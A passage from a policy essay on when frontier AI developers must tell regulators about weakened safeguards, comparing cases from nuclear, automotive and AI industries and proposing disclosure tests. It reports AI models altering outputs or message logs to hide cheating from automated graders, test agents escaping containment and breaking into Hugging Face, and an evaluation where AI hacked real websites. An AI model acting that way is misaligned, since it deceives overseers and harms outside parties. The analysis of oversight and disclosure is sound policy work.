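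The Hugging Face tests raise the same question. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The tests were designed to measure hacking, so SB 53's exception for tests meant to provoke deception might not apply.

### The European research exemption

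In the European Union, the argument is over whether the AI Act covers internal testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believed the research exemption covered such tests. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

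OpenAI's strongest argument concerns the research model, which it never intended to release. The agents reached the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. It would be odd, though, if a company had to follow the Act when it planned a careful trial on the open internet but not when its agents got there by accident.

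The exemption helps OpenAI less with GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. If the June preview put GPT-5.6 on the European market, OpenAI could not easily argue that the July tests came before the model's release. The Commission would still have to show that the tested version, which had reduced safeguards, was legally the same model.

A good argument for exempting research is that a laboratory required to satisfy a regulator before each experiment might learn about dangerous abilities too late. But developers are most likely to remove safeguards during research, so a broad exemption would keep officials from learning about these removals when the models have the least protection.

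Even a broad exemption might not excuse a misleading answer to the Commission. OpenAI also has models on the European market, so the Commission can demand information about how the company manages their risks and fine it for an incorrect or incomplete response. If the Commission asked which safeguards OpenAI removes from those models during testing, OpenAI could argue that the question was outside the Act, but answering it and omitting a safeguard would be much riskier.

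## Which weakened safeguards a regulator needs to know about

AI developers change their safeguards all the time, in both products and research, and a regulator does not need most of the details. The cases so far come from industries with very different rules, but together they suggest which changes a regulator would want to know about.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company weakened or left out | What it said | Who had a right to the truth | What stood in its place | Result |
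|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Anna | Left out a fault under the reactors | That nobody knew of or suspected faulting | The nuclear regulator | Nothing | $32,500 penalty over a fault that proved inactive |
| Volkswagen | Cut back pollution controls on the road | That the cars met the standards | EPA and buyers | Nothing | Guilty plea and a $2.8 billion criminal penalty |
| Cummins | Weakened pollution controls and left software off a required list, according to the government | An incomplete list of devices | EPA | Nothing | $1.675 billion in penalties, with no admission |
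| Boeing | Made MCAS more powerful and removed some of its limits | That MCAS worked only far outside normal flight | The FAA's training staff | Pilots, whom Boeing expected to react in four seconds | 346 deaths and a $2.51 billion settlement |
| Uber | Switched off Volvo's emergency braking, delayed its own and removed the second operator | Nothing | Nobody, under Arizona's rules | One operator | One death, and no criminal charge against the company |
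| Cruise | Left the dragging out of a crash report | That its car had hit a pedestrian | NHTSA | A video of the crash | About $2.1 million in fines and the loss of its permits |
| Facebook | Failed to keep users' data from a consulting firm | That misuse "could" happen | Investors | The firm's promise to delete the data | An appeals court let investors sue |
| Anthropic | Left weapons filters off for about 50,000 contractors | That the filters were among its protections | The public, under California law | Vetting by outside vendors | No clear misuse, and a higher risk rating |
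| OpenAI | Removed filters and other protections in hacking tests | That it kept its tests under strict control, according to California | The public | A sandbox and on-call staff | A break-in at Hugging Face and a pending lawsuit |

Where a safeguard was replaced, nobody had shown that the replacement would work. Boeing and Uber even had evidence that theirs would not, since one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly and Uber had caught operators using their phones.

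Several of the companies had sensible reasons for weakening their safeguards. Uber wanted to stop its cars from braking violently at false alarms, and OpenAI could not have measured its models' hacking ability with the filters on. A good reason may well justify switching off a safeguard, but a regulator who hears only the reason still does not know how much protection is left.

The cases differ most in how closely the consequences for the company matched the harm. VEPCO paid a penalty over a harmless fault, and the Cummins settlement covered 330,000 trucks whose unlisted software probably did not increase pollution. Uber's choices contributed to a death, but it had not filed a report that could be incomplete. The consequences depend heavily on what a company had to put in writing, which is a poor guide to how badly a regulator needed the missing fact.

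Another difference is that Volkswagen hid its software on purpose, whereas nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed that the filters were off. That matters a great deal for deciding punishment, but much less to a regulator trying to work out how dangerous a model is.

All of these cases became public because something went wrong or someone discovered an omission. No comparable list exists of weakened safeguards that turned out to be trivial, so the cases can suggest what a test should catch but not how many false alarms it would raise.

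### Five questions about a weakened safeguard

No court or agency has adopted the test below. It is a synthesis of these cases, meant for a developer deciding whether a regulator needs to hear about a weakened safeguard:

1. Did the safety conclusion rely on the safeguard?
2. How much does the risk rise without it?
3. What replaces it, and has anyone measured the replacement?
4. How widely and for how long is it off?
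5. Would an expert told of it have asked for more?

A developer can usually tell whether its conclusion relied on a safeguard by deleting the safeguard from its report and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections puts real-time classifiers first in a plan of six safeguards. Two of the three parts of its effectiveness analysis are about testing those classifiers, so very little of the analysis would remain without them.

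*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar idea from Delaney and others, in which a developer would update its report on internal use whenever a change invalidated its published safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. This works well if the safety case names the safeguards it depends on. It would have missed Uber's disabling of Volvo's braking, because Uber had not published a safety case. A large enough rise in risk should therefore count as material even when no document mentions the safeguard.

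The developer should give the rise in risk both as a ratio and as an amount, because either figure alone can mislead. When the nuclear operator switched off its pump's automatic start, the pump became ten times as likely to fail, but the plant's total risk of core damage rose by less than 1%. Conversely, a developer could describe a change as "only 95 more answers a month" when the number had risen from five to 100.

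Any measurement of the replacement has to come from realistic conditions, unlike Boeing's simulator tests, which left out some of the alarms.

The reach and length of a gap matter partly because they multiply the harm. A long gap is also evidence that the company's own checks do not work. Mowshowitz noted that in one Anthropic evaluation the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An official might worry more about this failure to notice than about any single run.

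Under the North Anna standard, a regulator needs to know about a weakened safeguard if an expert would have asked for more information about it. The expert would need the answers to the other questions to make that judgment, but they do not add up to a score. A developer that cannot answer one of them should assume that an expert would ask about it, and should get the answer from someone other than the engineer who wanted the safeguard turned off.

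Some changes clearly fail this test. Suppose a filter crashes for one minute, and the developer checks the 200 conversations it missed and finds no problems. The safety conclusion relied on the filter, but hardly any expert would want to know more about that minute unless the crashes became frequent.

### What to disclose about a human backstop

"Human review" could mean that a specialist approves every action before it happens, or that a contractor reads a few transcripts the following week. A developer that relies on people should state at least:

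- what the person sees, such as the whole conversation, a summary or only an alert, and whether they can tell from it what the consequences would be;
- how often they look, meaning the share of cases they check and how many each person handles in a shift;
- how fast they must act to prevent harm, and how fast people acted in realistic tests;
- whether they can stop the system on their own authority, and what they can undo afterwards.

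Many AI agents that write and run code ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers using the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

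Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless, but it suggests it more strongly given that users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans.

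The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much human review adds to an automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch what a filter misses, or multiply the two failure rates to estimate how safe the combination is.

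People did considerably better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually let about 40% of those seven through, compared with about 46% for an automated reviewer.

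User-set limits gave the weakest protection of the three setups in Yan's experiment, although they sound strong. The third group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and then let through about 60% of the agent's overreaching actions. They mostly told the agent to ask rather than choosing a firm "allow" or "never", and then said yes when it asked. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

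People stopped about 60% of the bad actions in one study and about 14% in the other, probably in part because the bad actions were not equally rare. Yan's participants saw seven in 18, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. A person reading a chatbot's conversations might see one in 100,000. A developer that borrows a catch rate from another study could badly misjudge how much its own reviewers catch.

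What people see when they approve an agent's actions also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and recommends showing more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's plans, reasoning and tool choices can appear faster than anyone can properly review. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

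Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills needed to take over, which leaves them poorly prepared when they have to. Their position paper relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation, but the lapse of Uber's operator in Tempe fits the pattern well.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken full effect. That authority is only useful if reviewers know when to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and still let the hacking test continue. A developer should therefore also state which findings require a reviewer to stop the agent, as OpenAI now does with its 30-minute rule.

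The same framework recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known failures among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. That catch rate is probably the most useful number a developer could give a regulator, but it can go out of date. According to Boone, California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A catch rate measured with last year's model may therefore overstate how many failures reviewers would catch with this year's.

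Anthropic's announcement of auto mode is a fairly good example of how to disclose that one safeguard is replacing another. The company published catch rates for both the human check and the software replacing it. It disclosed that the software missed 7% of test attacks, and it advised users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

### An example: "automated and human review"

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a month. In 100 of them, the user asks for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A filter stops 95 of these requests, and the model answers the other five. Afterwards, reviewers read a random 1% of all conversations and recognise 80% of the dangerous ones they read.

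In January the developer publishes a system card concluding that the risk of misuse is low because of "automated and human review". In March the developer switches the filter off for everyone because it has also been blocking legitimate chemistry questions, but leaves the system card online unchanged. The developer could argue that "automated and human review" is literally true, since software still picks the conversations that reviewers read.

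| Each month | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests the model answers | 5 | 100 |
| Answered requests that reviewers notice | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Answered requests that nobody notices | 4.96 | 99.2 |

The reviewers now find 20 times as many dangerous conversations as before, only because there are more to find, but a careless manager could conclude that human review is working better. In about 45% of months they will find none, which the same manager could take to mean that nobody is asking for dangerous help.

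Hiring more reviewers would not replace the filter. Even if they read all 10 million conversations, they would recognise only 80 of the dangerous ones, and the model would already have answered. Suppose a serious attacker needs 20 conversations to get useful help. If reviewers read 1% of conversations, the chance that they notice any of the 20 is about 15%.

The 80% recognition rate is also generous. Reading 100,000 conversations a month at two minutes each takes about 20 full-time reviewers. Only one of those conversations is dangerous, so each reviewer will see a dangerous one about once every 20 months. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the whole team would notice one about every seven months.

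All five questions point towards telling the regulator. The system card's conclusion relied on the filter. Without it, the model answers 20 times as many dangerous requests, or 95 more each month. The remaining reviewers notice fewer than one in 100 of these answers and cannot prevent any. By early June the filter has been off for every user for three months, allowing about 285 extra answers. An expert who learned this would want to know when the filter would be restored and whether anyone had searched the old conversations.

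The legal tests give less consistent results. Under *Kungys*, the omission is material because the truth would naturally tend to influence an official deciding whether to investigate. The reasonable expert from the North Anna case would also consider it material.

An investor might not consider the missing filter important. Suppose one answered request in 10 million leads to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The 1,140 extra answers a year would then add about $11 million to the expected annual harm, and shareholders would bear little of it. Even the full amount would be trivial for a developer worth $500 billion. But news of the missing filter could still bring lawsuits or a ban, so a court applying *TSC Industries* and *Basic* could reasonably decide either way.

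The Federal Trade Commission would start by presuming that a safety claim matters to consumers. The developer could reply that system cards are for specialists and that few customers read them. That might persuade the Commission that ordinary buyers were not misled, but it is a bad answer to a regulator, because regulators are among the specialists who read system cards.

A reader who sees "automated and human review" will assume that software checks conversations for danger, not that it picks a random sample, so the phrase is a half-truth. Under a statute like the one in *Thompson*, which forbids only false statements, the developer might escape liability. California's SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, but because the card was accurate in January, the attorney general would have to show that the developer repeated the claim after switching the filter off. The good-faith exception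 would not protect the developer for long, because the people responsible for the card could hardly claim to believe it once they learned the filter was off.

The developer's duty to report would be clearer if it had signed the European code of practice. It would then have to update its report to the AI Office, because its reason for accepting the risk no longer holds.

### An adequate disclosure

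The developer could tell the regulator everything it needs at first in about 140 words:

> On March 2 we switched off, for all users, the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, because it was also blocking legitimate chemistry questions. It is still off. In our January tests it stopped 95% of dangerous requests. We estimate that our model now answers about 100 such requests a month, up from 5. Reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, usually the next day. When we planted dangerous conversations in their queue, they recognised 80%. We therefore expect them to notice about one of the 100. They can suspend the account, but the user will already have the answer. We withdraw our system card's conclusion that the risk of misuse is low, because it relied on the filter. We are searching all conversations since March 2 and will send you the results, with a new risk assessment, by June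 30.

The notice would have been better in March, before the first extra answer. It gives no details of how the filter works or how to get past it.

The public version can be shorter while the filter is off:

> A safeguard has changed since we published our January system card. Our conclusion about misuse relied on that safeguard and no longer holds. We have given the regulator the details and will publish them once we have restored the safeguard.

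The developer should put this notice at the top of the system card and strike out "automated and human review". Otherwise, someone who opens the card from an old link would still read the January conclusion.

### Objections to wider disclosure

A regulator who received a notice like this for every adjusted setting would soon stop reading them. The five questions filter out many trivial changes. Charnock and colleagues also endorse an idea from Delaney and others that a report should be only as detailed as the increase in risk since the last one requires. If little has changed, the developer mostly reaffirms its previous report.

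That would help, but probably not completely. Charnock and colleagues concede that significant changes may be frequent, and that companies might therefore rush their reports or describe their internal use improperly. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer has to inventory its internal models, and later reports to take fairly little effort. They did not measure the effort for either. When a developer deliberately switches off a safeguard, somebody has presumably already thought about why, so writing down the reason should not take long.

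A more serious worry is that a notice could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues say that explaining how a developer trains a model to behave well will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing a particular classifier or monitor might. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic redacted text that it expected would directly increase the risk of misuse.

Keeping a gap secret protects less when outsiders can easily find it themselves. Anyone can discover that a public chatbot has no weapons filter by asking it a forbidden question, so hiding the fact protects very little. Secrecy protected more in the case of Anthropic's contractor gap, because an outsider would have had to learn that the platforms were unfiltered and then get a job on one. That is a good reason to delay a public notice until the filter is back on, but not to delay telling the regulator.

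Companies also worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had publicly supported the evaluators' independence. People familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises might carry secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having a company's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

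A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. This is a real problem for disclosures about how much AI speeds up a company's research, because the evidence also describes the company's methods. It is a much weaker objection to reporting a disabled safeguard, since a competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing that a filter was off from March to June. The names of exempt customers could be commercially sensitive, but a regulator could keep them confidential.

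In its pilot report, Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive text only where it thought the public benefit did not justify revealing it. That standard is more careful than a blanket claim of secrecy, but it has a weakness: Anthropic made the judgment itself, even though METR saw the redacted text.

Any omission looks worse once people know what happened next. Two SEC commissioners made this complaint in the case of companies that had described cyber risks as hypothetical, and it applies to AI too. OpenAI's alert of June 27 stands out now because of what followed, but at the time it was one of many things the staff had to attend to.

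The best protection is a record made at the time of the decision. Nuclear operators already write an evaluation when they change a plant without a licence amendment. If an AI developer wrote down its answers to the five questions on the day it switched off a safeguard, a regulator could later judge those answers by the evidence available that day. If the developer honestly estimated 10 extra answers a month and the actual number was 95, that error alone should not be treated as a lie. If nobody knew about a gap, the fair date to judge from is the day the company discovered it, or the day an ordinary check would have revealed it.

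### Reporting to a regulator in confidence

Confidential reporting addresses most concerns about attackers and trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend a high-level report for the public and a more detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. A company would also find it easier to admit an embarrassing weakness to an official than to the press.

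But officials who know about a problem do not always act on it. At North Anna, the regulator's staff did not promptly pass on what they knew about the fault, and the public learned of it from local newspapers. If every notice about a weakened safeguard stayed secret, outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had investigated it.

The public therefore needs to know at least that something is missing and whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies' further redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A regulator could do something similar every quarter by publishing how many weakened safeguards each developer had reported and whether any undermined a published safety conclusion.

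Someone also has to check the confidential version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors verify information too sensitive to publish and confirm that companies have redacted their public statements only where appropriate. It also warns that checking trivial claims is of limited value. An auditor who checked only whether the invented chatbot company had "automated and human review" would find some software and 20 reviewers, and would have to confirm the claim. The auditor needs a standard to apply, such as a minimum share of dangerous requests that the safeguards must stop.

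Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that relies on a company for its next invitation may hesitate to publish bad news. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. The trust had not demanded one for the August report, according to The Next Web. A regulator with the power to appoint the reviewer could get an outside review without waiting for the trust to demand it.

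### Proposals for frontier AI reporting

The proposal from Charnock and colleagues is among the most detailed so far. It covers models that developers use inside the company for sensitive work such as AI research, evaluating other models or generating training data. They suggest 15 or so disclosures about what these models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge, and they single out four as the most important:

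- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safety measures are in place;
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The request for a proportion is an improvement, because nobody can answer it with a phrase like "human oversight". A regulator would still need the reviewers' catch rate, since an expert who reviews every change may approve nearly all of them out of habit. The question about safety measures has a bigger gap, because a developer could naturally answer "automated and human review" even with the filter off. The question would work better if it also covered which of those measures had been off at any time since the last report, for whom and for how long.

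Their longer list includes a question about how the developer has tested its safeguards by trying to defeat them. That question might have helped with Anthropic's filters, since having to describe its tests might have prompted the company to try the filters from a contractor's account.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer significantly changes how it uses these models. The requirement to report sooner matters more, because if the invented developer had reported only every 90 days, its model could have given about 285 extra dangerous answers before the regulator found out. But that requirement would have to cover changes to safeguards as well as changes in use, and it needs a deadline in days, like the one for nuclear operators.

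Charnock and colleagues also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, partly because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic, since Volkswagen and Boeing both misled their regulators despite knowing they were leaving a written record. Charnock and colleagues do acknowledge that outsiders may find a report hard to verify, and they call for stronger external oversight.

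An itemised list would also address a weakness in the five questions, which is that a developer answers them about itself. One that wants to keep quiet can usually persuade itself that no expert would care. If the rule instead required a confidential entry for every safeguard that a published safety conclusion relies on and that has been off for more than, say, a day, the developer would not have to judge whether the change mattered. Each entry could be one line giving the safeguard, the dates, the users affected, the replacement and its measured catch rate. The developer would then use the five questions only to decide which entries to make public. This would produce some pointless entries, as EPA's list of emission devices does, but an official can skip a harmless entry much more easily than discover a missing one.

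Congress also has a reporting bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), which was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
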